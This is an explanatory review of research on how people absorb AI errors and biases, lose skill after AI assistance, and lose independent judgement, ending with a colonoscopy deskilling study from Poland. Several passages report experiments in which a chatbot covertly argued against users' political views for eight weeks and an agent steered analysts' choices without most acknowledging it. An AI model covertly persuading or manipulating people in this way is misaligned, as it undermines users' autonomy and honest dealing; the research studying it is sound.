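| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1%, then 1% |

If we subtract the errors that people make anyway, participants kept about 45% of the extra errors in the second experiment, 87% in the third and 74% in the medical one. It isn't clear why the share was so much lower in the second experiment, which gave people more practice with the model than the third did.

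People varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the standard deviation of individual error rates was 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 if everyone had had the same one-in-three chance of misclassifying each of the ten 40/60 samples. Some people must have kept making the model's error most of the time, while others made it rarely or never.

Many participants also noticed that the model made mistakes. When the researchers asked at the end, 58% of those with the model in the second experiment said they had detected errors, as did 81% of participants in the third. The answers don't show when they noticed the errors or in which samples, so some may have noticed only late.

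The same small group of researchers ran all of these experiments, using the same task. They found the pattern again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), where even people who had read a warning made more errors than people who never had the model. The effect is therefore repeatable, but other researchers still need to test it with other materials.

### A learned error or less effort?

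Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped looking closely while the model was labelling the samples and been slow to start again, or they may have acquired a bias by learning a new boundary between positive and negative samples.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials that show how losing an AI assistant affects people when it has given them no errors to learn. In the first two, online participants solved fraction problems, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. After 11 or 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning, with three problems left. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers,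 and they could skip any problem.

In the first trial, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%. People who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But this comparison was flawed, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. Together, this rule and an attention check removed 6 of 191 people from the assisted group and 43 of 163 from the unassisted group.

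In the second trial, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. The differences were larger in a third trial, which used reading comprehension questions, at 76% against 89% for correct answers and 8% against 1% for skipping.

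Some of the gap in the fraction trials may have arisen because the assisted group learned less. Participants saw the correct solution after each wrong answer, and people without the assistant gave more wrong answers, so they saw more solutions and got more practice. The assisted group's results would still count as deskilling, but they don't show that people lost an ability they had at the start. In the second trial, the decline was concentrated among the 61% who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

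Reduced effort of this kind cannot explain the pattern of errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments, because someone who only glances at tissue samples should mistake a slightly dark sample for a light one about as often as the reverse. In the second experiment, people who no longer had the model misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples but only 2% of the 60/40 samples, which were their mirror image and which the model had labelled correctly. In the third, the figures were 33% and 1%. A preference for the word "positive" cannot explain the difference either, because half of the participants had learned the rule with the colours reversed.

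People's answers for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells also suggest that the boundary had moved. These samples had no correct answer, and the model had never labelled any of them. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the model put 58% of them in the category that it had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for people who had always worked alone. The figures were 74% and 53% in the third experiment, and 76% and 39% among the medical students.

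People may have shifted the boundary for a sensible reason. Nobody counts 2,500 cells by eye, so participants had to estimate. If a sample looked slightly light to them but a usually accurate system treated every such sample as dark, they might conclude that their own eye was a little off. That inference would be reasonable even though the system was wrong about these samples, and the resulting error would still be an acquired bias.

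Low effort could still help the learned error persist, since a careful look at a 40/60 sample should be enough to correct it. But in the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the unassisted samples, though they should have if people only needed a moment to readjust.

People may also keep useful habits from a model's correct predictions. The medical students who had used the model later made almost no errors on the samples it had labelled correctly, compared with an error rate of 2% among the other students. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because 2% is about 13 wrong answers out of 645, and a few careless students could have given most of them. The analysis also treated every answer as independent, even though each student gave many.

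### From people to a model and back to people

Vicente and Matute designed their model's error themselves, but in practice models often learn errors from the human decisions in their training data. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, in which a bias passed from one group of people to a model, and from the model to other people.

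They first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. This slight bias was strongest at the start, at 56.7%, and had mostly faded by the later trials.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new arrays, half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and nearly unbiased, so it was capable of doing the task well.

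The bias grew because people's answers were noisy, agreeing with the truth only 63% of the time. When a picture gives little clue to its label, the best guess is the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two artificial sets of labels, both 53% "more sad". When the labels were otherwise correct, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they were random, it answered "more sad" every time, because no other strategy can match random labels more often.

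Next, 50 new people did the task alone, then completed 300 trials with the network. On each of these trials they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, and 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad" when working with the network. That share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. This experiment followed the same people as they drifted gradually towards the model, whereas Noti and Chen compared separate groups. But the network was still present, so the drift is evidence of imitation and not yet of an acquired bias.

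### Does it matter that the source is a machine?

To compare the network with human partners, Glickman and Sharot had another 50 people study the first group's answers and then judge new arrays. These people answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, so they roughly reproduced the first group's bias without enlarging it. Further groups then worked with answers from either the network or these people. The researchers told some groups the true source and others a false one.

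| Source of the answers | What participants believed it was | Rise in "more sad" initial judgements | Switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Human | 0.9 points | 11% |

The last rise, among people whose human partners were labelled as human, was small enough to be due to chance. Glickman and Sharot conclude that both the network's answers and the AI label made people more biased over time.

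The comparison somewhat overstates how much more readily people learn from a machine's answers than from a person's, because the network was also far more biased than the human partners. Its answers were about 15 points above an even split, compared with about 5 for theirs. Participants who thought the source was an AI absorbed roughly two-fifths of the network's bias and half of the human partners' bias. Those who thought it was human absorbed about a quarter and a fifth, respectively. These fractions are rough because they come from small differences between groups of 50. They suggest that believing the source was a machine accounted for much of the effect, and that the network's answers biased participants more mainly because those answers were more biased to begin with.

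The table also shows that how often people switch does not reliably indicate how much they imitate. People switched nearly twice as often after seeing human answers labelled as AI as after seeing the network's answers labelled as human, but their initial judgements shifted less.

### Accurate models, and influence that people do not notice

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 points on average, and one was noisy but not biased. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

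Participants overestimated by 0.6 points on average before they used any algorithm, and by 2.7 points when they worked with the biased one. They had therefore adopted about 8% of its bias after 30 trials. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the order of the algorithms varied and people improved more with the accurate one than with the other two.

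Participants judged that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had changed their estimates equally. Participants therefore underrated the biased algorithm's influence compared with the accurate one's. They rated the biased and noisy algorithms as about equally influential. These ratings don't show that participants thought the biased algorithm had no effect.

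Professionals can also overlook how much an AI has shaped their reasoning. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent to evaluate a farm advice programme. At each of four steps they had two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts used at least one of its arguments, but only 15% openly acknowledged doing so. The agent was available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether its influence lasts after it is taken away.

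Only one of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments tested people's judgements after exposure. It used images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, Stable Diffusion showed White men in 85% of the images, although men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces, both before and after seeing the generated images for a second and a half at a time. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

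This shift appeared after participants had stopped seeing the images, unlike the drift with faces or dots. But they may have taken the images as information about who works in finance. The question has no single correct answer, and 85% is much higher than most people would have guessed.

### Does the loop keep going?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that biases compound across generations of models because biased outputs shape people's decisions, which then become training data for the next model. Glickman and Sharot's main experiment supports one round of this process, in which bias passes from people to a model and from the model back to people. The experiment did not include a second network trained on the answers of people who had worked with the first.

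A second network might well have been more biased, since noisy answers that were 53% "more sad" had been enough to produce a model at 65%, and the people at the end of the chain had reached 61%. But two things could limit the bias. The first group's bias faded with practice when no model was there, and people may resist a model once its bias becomes obvious. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite hiring experiments in which participants mirrored a system's moderate racial preferences but resisted extreme ones. Such resistance could make the bias level off. Where it levelled off would depend on how large a bias has to be before people notice it, which nobody has measured for this loop.

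### Eight weeks of argument with little effect

Long exposure to a slanted system does not always change people much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For one group, a chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

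Part of the explanation is probably that people hold political opinions more firmly than a rule about coloured cells that they learned a few minutes ago, and a chatbot arguing against an opinion has to overcome the person's existing reasons for it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a single conversation moved the same sort of opinion by 21 points.

Frequency probably matters more. Vicente and Matute's model labelled every sample, and Glickman and Sharot's network answered 300 times in a row. A chatbot that argues only when someone mentions an economic policy may do so just a few times in eight weeks. The network also answered the question that the participant had just considered and was about to face again, whereas a person may not connect a chatbot's passing argument with any decision of their own.

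The success of the open conversation fits this explanation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat skilled human persuaders largely by supplying more information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A conversation devoted to one policy leaves room for much more information than scattered remarks do.

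The difference in feedback is less clear-cut. People rarely find out whether an opinion about economic policy was correct, so the chatbot's users would have received little correction if their views drifted. The participants who classified tissue samples could have checked any label by looking at the cells, but many still kept the error. If the chance to check were the main protection, the results should have been the other way round.

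The eight-week experiment is therefore good evidence against the broad claim that long contact with a slanted AI is enough to change what people think. It is less relevant to someone like the court clerk, who sees a number for every file and has to produce the same kind of number for the next one.

### How long does an acquired bias last?

None of these experiments tested whether people kept making a classification error after the session in which they learned it. Vicente and Matute's participants went straight from the assisted samples to 25 or 40 unassisted ones, although Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term". Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effects they found last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant and say they do not know whether the decline would last for hours or days.

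Studies of political opinions have followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. These effects lasted for weeks, but the results may not carry over to perceptual habits. People can remember an argument and repeat it to themselves, whereas a shift in where someone draws the line between light and dark tissue involves no argument to remember. That shift might fade quickly with ordinary practice, or it might persist because nothing prompts the person to question it.

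These studies also don't show whether people would unlearn a model's error if they began to see how their cases turned out. Vicente and colleagues gave the medical students no information about their accuracy during the main task, and the 2023 experiments followed much the same procedure. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, the accurate algorithm in effect showed people the truth, and they improved. But the average improvement combines people who met that algorithm before the biased one with people who met it afterwards, so we can't tell whether seeing the truth undid a learned bias. Liu and colleagues did show correct solutions, but to people whose assistant had made no errors. Even with feedback, the clerk might not see the outcomes that matter most. If the court detains a defendant because the clerk has overrated his risk, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial.

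## When does copying an algorithm lose something of value?

Vicente and Matute built an error into their model, so people who copied its answers on the affected samples could only get worse. Outside the laboratory, an organisation usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do. If a clerk sees thousands of such a model's estimates and begins to judge more like it, that may be ordinary learning, like a trainee picking up the habits of a better colleague. The clerk would then rate defendants more accurately, even when the system was down.

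Many people would do better if they copied algorithms more. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons between people working with AI and people or AI working alone. People with AI did 0.63 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Where the AI was better than people, the shortfall was 0.54, so on average these people would have scored higher by handing in the AI's answers unchanged. Where people were better than the AI, people with AI did 0.46 better than people alone.

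Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied what people do when they disagree with an AI, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and 13 in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. People adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They therefore got 17 or 18 of these 34 cases right, whereas they would have got 21 right if they had always adopted the AI's answer.

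### What a less accurate judge can add

Copying can still destroy something, because a person who is worse than the model overall may be wrong about different cases. Suppose a model and a nurse each estimate how many days patients will stay in hospital, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. The model's errors have a variance of 1 and the nurse's a variance of 2. Their errors are independent, so knowing how far off the model is for a patient gives no hint of how far off she is. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives the model two-thirds of the weight and the nurse one-third. Its error variance is

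(2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 2/3

The nurse's error variance is twice the model's, yet using her estimates removes a third of the model's error variance.

If she becomes a near copy of the model, her own error variance falls from 2 to about 1, and anyone reviewing her work would record a large improvement. But the error variance of the best combination of her estimate and the model's rises from 2/3 to about 1, because the hospital now has nearly the same estimate twice.

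Copying part of the way can be a pure gain. If the nurse moves a share *s* of the way from her own estimate to the model's, her error variance is

(1 − *s*)² × 2 + *s*² × 1

The variance of her estimate is lowest when *s* is two-thirds, where it equals 2/3, the same as the best combination of her original estimate and the model's. The loss comes from moving further towards the model. At nine-tenths of the way, her variance is 0.83, still better than the model's. But a hospital that averages her estimate with the model's, as a second opinion, gets a variance of 0.91, compared with 0.75 before she copied anything. A statistician who knew that she always moved exactly nine-tenths of the way could subtract the model's part and recover her original estimate. In practice nobody knows the share, and if she rounds to whole days, the calculation multiplies the rounding error by ten.

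This arithmetic applies to copying the model's estimate for each patient. Copying only its general tendencies can lose less information. Someone who learns only to avoid extreme answers can still rank most cases as before, so when zero ratings nearly disappeared in Noti and Chen's experiment, the ratings may have lost little information about particular defendants.

### When everyone copies the same model

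Forecasting teams and medical panels often pool several people's judgements. If *n* people each have an error variance of *v*, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

*v* [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that people do not share. If 25 nurses make independent errors with a variance of 2, the error of their average has a variance of 2/25, or 0.08. If all 25 become near copies of the model, so that their errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average is 0.9 + 0.1/25, or about 0.90. Each nurse's error variance has halved, but the variance of the group's average is now about eleven times as large. Adding more copiers would hardly help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.9, which is still higher than the 0.67 from averaging just three of the original nurses.

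The loss would be smaller in practice than in the example, because people who trained together and read the same charts don't make independent errors. If the nurses' errors had a correlation of 0.3 before they copied the model, their average would have a variance of 0.66, and copying would raise it only to 0.90. Above a correlation of about 0.43, copying would lower the variance. How much a group loses therefore depends on how correlated its members' errors were before it began using the model, which organisations rarely measure.

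Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, using an analytical model, experiments and a simulation. They found that people who interact with an AI become more accurate individually, but their answers grow more alike and each person's unique human knowledge declines. They compare such people to Borgs, cyborgs that perform strongly but have no individuality.

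An invented example shows how both changes can happen at once. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. A person working alone gets 70 right, including 12 of the 20 that the model gets wrong, and those 12 reflect unique human knowledge. After working with the model, the person gets 82 right, but only 4 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Suppose also that 25 such people vote on every image, that they err independently, and that the images the model gets right are all equally hard for them, as are the images it gets wrong. Before they worked with the model, the majority would have been right on about 96 images. Afterwards it would be right on about 80, which is 16 fewer and matches the model's own score, even though each person now gets 12 more images right.

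Fügener and colleagues simulated crowds using data from their experiments and found the same kind of reversal, with groups of people who interacted with AI far less effective than groups who didn't. They also tried ways of getting both benefits, such as personalising the AI's advice, and report that these worked well for individuals and crowds. A plausible reason is that people who receive different advice have less reason to converge on the same answers. In practice, the amount of harm depends on whether anyone pools the answers. A court that assigns one clerk to each file doesn't pool them, so it loses no wisdom of crowds when its clerks come to agree. It does lose the chance that a second clerk would notice what the first had missed.

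Managers who give AI to a group of experts hope that each expert will add something to it. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an arrangement in which experts use their own knowledge to adjust an AI's forecast and a manager averages the results. By the formula above, this works to the extent that the experts adjust the forecast, because the average of 25 unadjusted forecasts is the same as the AI's forecast.

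Berger and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the value of independent judgement. The researchers compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When the researchers simulated this procedure using people's unaided decisions, it beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. If both people had judged every case exactly as the AI did, the procedure would have produced the same answers as the AI alone.

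This advantage required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with one advised person, not two. The procedure also did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, despite never having seen it, so the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people as well. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements, and at these rates the procedure would get about 21 of them right, the same as always following the AI. Averaged over these tasks, two independent people used this way were a better safeguard than one advised person, but they seem to have added little to the AI's own accuracy.

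### Testing whether people know something the model lacks

Comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms cannot show whether copying an algorithm would destroy knowledge that only people have. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two factors, only one of which is recorded. A model uses the recorded factor precisely, while an expert considers both but notices only whether each is high or low. The model may well predict better, but the expert's judgements contain information about the unrecorded factor that no analysis of the records could supply.

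*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of doctors and patients to introduce a test that looks only at cases a model cannot tell apart. If two patients match on every fact the model uses, it must give them the same score. If doctors' decisions still tend to pick out the patient who fares worse, the doctors must know something that those facts do not include.

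Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. A doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. The standard aid for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. They counted admitting a patient as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time.

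The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. For each pair, they used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions. They then counted the errors across all pairs, and repeated the process 1,000 times. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, their real decisions should have done no better than the shuffled ones, but none of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well. A swap can change the number of errors only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one of them had a bad outcome. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the right patient.

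The case for having these doctors copy the score is weaker than their overall accuracy suggests. They were right for about 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right for about 79%. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1%. A rule as cautious as the doctors, admitting everyone who scored above 0, was right for 53% of patients. However, the doctors' extra knowledge made a visible difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs.

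Exact matches become rare when a model uses many facts, or whole images. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the researchers therefore look for groups of cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable". They first choose a class of models that someone could realistically use. A group qualifies if, within it, the predictions of every model *f* in that class are almost unrelated to the outcome *Y*:

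|Cov(*f*, *Y*)| ≤ *α*

where *α* is a small number. The test is then whether the human judgement still varies with the outcome inside the group. If its covariance with the outcome is *C*, then a straight line fitted to the human judgements has a mean squared error at least 4*C*² − 2*α* lower than that of any model in the class. With a negligible *α*, a covariance of 0.05 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.01.

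The same emergency patients fell into seven such groups, which simple decision trees could not usefully split further. The doctors' decisions were still informative within these groups, but using them to predict outcomes for 724 new patients reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant difference. The doctors' knowledge seems to have mattered most in one group. A policy of consulting them only there, and following a fixed rule for the other 86% of patients, would have cut admissions among patients who did not need care from 77.0% to 53.6%. It would have caught 97.4% of those who did need care, below the 99% that clinical guidelines call for. A doctor who came to imitate the model would therefore lose little of value with most patients, but more with the few in that group.

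People can know something an algorithm doesn't even when both have the same information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists and the models had only the X-rays to work from. All eight models answered yes for 148 patients, or 29.6%. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. Another cleared 8 and missed 7, and the third cleared 20 and missed 29.

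The radiologists could partly tell apart patients whom every model treated alike, but none of them got noticeably more answers right than the models. Their readings would be valuable if a false alarm were worse than a missed case, or if someone combined them with other evidence. The study may also slightly overstate their skill, because it used the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, and those radiologists may share their habits.

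### Why is it hard to tell good copying from bad?

People can keep what they know and copy the rest only if they recognise when the model is right, and they are not very good at this. In an experiment by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, 2019), people could classify each item themselves or hand it to an AI. People and the AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which items to hand over to the person. A dislike of algorithms did not explain why people delegated badly.

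Outcome feedback should help, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, getting about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer, an always-wrong assistant always argued for the incorrect answer, and a mixed assistant did each half of the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded the student.

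| Fifth conversation | Told the outcomes? | Helpful assistant | Mixed assistant | Always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the student's least confident answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: the student's least confident answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: a correct answer the student felt sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: a correct answer the student felt sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

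Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce an assistant's influence. In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded more people than the helpful one, 48% against 38%, but with about 50 people in each group that gap could easily be due to chance. Students trusted the assistant at first and lost trust only when they saw it fail. Those without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the helpful one, so they somewhat suspected a problem but did not act on it.

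The third experiment complicates the case for feedback. The final advice was wrong in every group, including the group with the helpful assistant. Students who had learned that the helpful assistant was reliable abandoned a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had not learned this. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them easier to mislead when a good one was wrong. We should expect both effects from people who learn sensibly from a track record. A clerk who found out what happened to every defendant would come to rely on a good model, and would therefore miss some of its rare errors.

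The students could sometimes tell true arguments from false ones. Their first conversation was always about a question they felt sure of. In the first two experiments combined, assistants that disagreed with them in that conversation persuaded them 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure of, where they most needed advice, true arguments had no advantage.

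A court's risk score comes without an argument, and much of the persuasion in these experiments came from arguments. In the third experiment, a bare statement of the assistant's answer persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. Feedback still seemed to help students tell the helpful assistant from the always-wrong one. With feedback, bare statements from the helpful assistant persuaded 25% of students and those from the always-wrong assistant persuaded 6%, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Jones and colleagues measured only whether people accepted advice on the current question. They did not test whether students later reasoned like the assistant on new questions, so the experiments are evidence about whether people can recognise a model worth copying, not about imitation itself.

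The design also removed one way people normally judge an adviser. Someone who is usually right can judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, and Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people used human advisers' confident agreement in this way. The students were wrong on half of the early questions, and the assistant agreed with them on half, so they could not use agreement to judge its accuracy. Imitation would make agreement a poor guide in ordinary work too. After a year with the model, the clerk's first estimates match its scores more often. The clerk may take this as evidence that the scores are good, but it is not evidence if the clerk learned to make those estimates from the model.

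Even with complete feedback, the clerk couldn't tell from a single outcome whether 20% or 30% was the better estimate, because a defendant either turns up or doesn't. To tell the two apart by the usual standard of two standard errors, the clerk would need the outcomes of about 75 similar defendants, all of them released. Many of the judgements for which organisations buy predictive models can't be checked one at a time against a right answer, as judgements about tissue samples and quiz questions can.

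### When does copying cost nothing?

Copying an accurate model loses nothing if the person has no information about the case beyond what the model uses. Noti and Chen's participants had almost no such information, and the same may be true in many online experiments. Doctors in a hospital are more likely to have it, because they talk to their patients. Models that use clinical notes and images as well as tables of figures will include some of the information that only people have now. They will still lack whatever nobody writes down, and a clerk who has learned to ignore the employer's remark in the corridor is unlikely to start recording it for the next version of the model.

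The setting also has to stay the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah note that their results apply to a fixed population of cases, and not to situations that change over time or in which predictions influence outcomes. Suppose the court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, and more of them turn up. A model trained on older records will overestimate defendants' risk of missing a hearing until someone retrains it. A clerk with an independent sense of risk and news of who appeared might notice the problem within months, but one who has absorbed the old estimates will find them natural. Rapid progress in AI could make this worse, because the more often an organisation replaces its model, the sooner its staff will have habits learned from a version it no longer uses.

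Independent errors matter only if someone pools several opinions or uses a person to check the model. If a clerk decides alone and nobody combines that decision with other opinions, all that matters is whether copying makes the clerk's own judgements better or worse. But courts and hospitals usually keep a person involved partly as a check. They could use a second model instead, though different language models often make the same mistakes.

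As models improve, a separate human opinion adds less to average accuracy, which strengthens the case for copying on tasks like the hospital example. If the model's error variance in that example fell from 1 to 0.1 while the nurse's stayed at 2, the best combination of their estimates would have a variance of 0.095. Her estimate would reduce the variance by about 5%, down from a third. Simply averaging the two estimates would give a variance of 0.525, about five times that of the model alone.

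That calculation treats the model's errors as small amounts of noise spread over every case. Some of a good model's errors may be large and rare, such as a score that counts someone else's convictions. If one score in a thousand is wrong in this way, a clerk who stops noticing such errors will barely lower the court's average accuracy, and a study of a few hundred cases would probably not detect the drop.

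## Has this been seen in professionals at work?

Most people in the experiments on copying were lay volunteers or students who worked with a model for a single session. Field studies can follow professionals who use the same tool for months, but the results are hard to interpret because workplaces change for many reasons at once and seldom have a comparison group of staff who never see the tool.

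### A fall in detection in Poland

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now analyse the live video and mark possible growths. The usual measure of doctors' skill is their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

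Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who used it regularly also did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

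In about three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without the tool (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

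The study compares two periods, and other things besides the tool changed between them. If the tool caused the fall, this is deskilling, at least while the tool was in use.

### What else changed that winter?

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences and point out that more men should have raised the detection rate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second, so the groups may have differed in ways that no adjustment could correct.

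Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of this confounding probably remains. She also finds it unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out (withdrawal time), and doctors who hurry this step find less.

The results from the days with AI make a change in the patients more plausible. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), a lower rate than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier randomised trial, this tool raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, the detection rate without it would have been about 21% for patients like these, and lost skill would not be needed to explain the 22.4% on days without AI.

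Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that past trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. The doctors in those trials typically worked both with and without AI. If using it made them worse at working without it, the trials compared AI with an artificially poor alternative. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors in its control group had used AI at all. The Polish figures fit both readings. To choose between them, researchers would need a group of doctors who worked through the same winter without the tool.

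Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a limitation and attribute it mainly to the suspended screening programme. Some of the extra colonoscopies may therefore have replaced screening examinations that the study did not count. The totals may also be a poor measure of workload. Each of the four centres contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, which looks more like a target of 200 than a complete count, although the paper says the study covered all eligible procedures.

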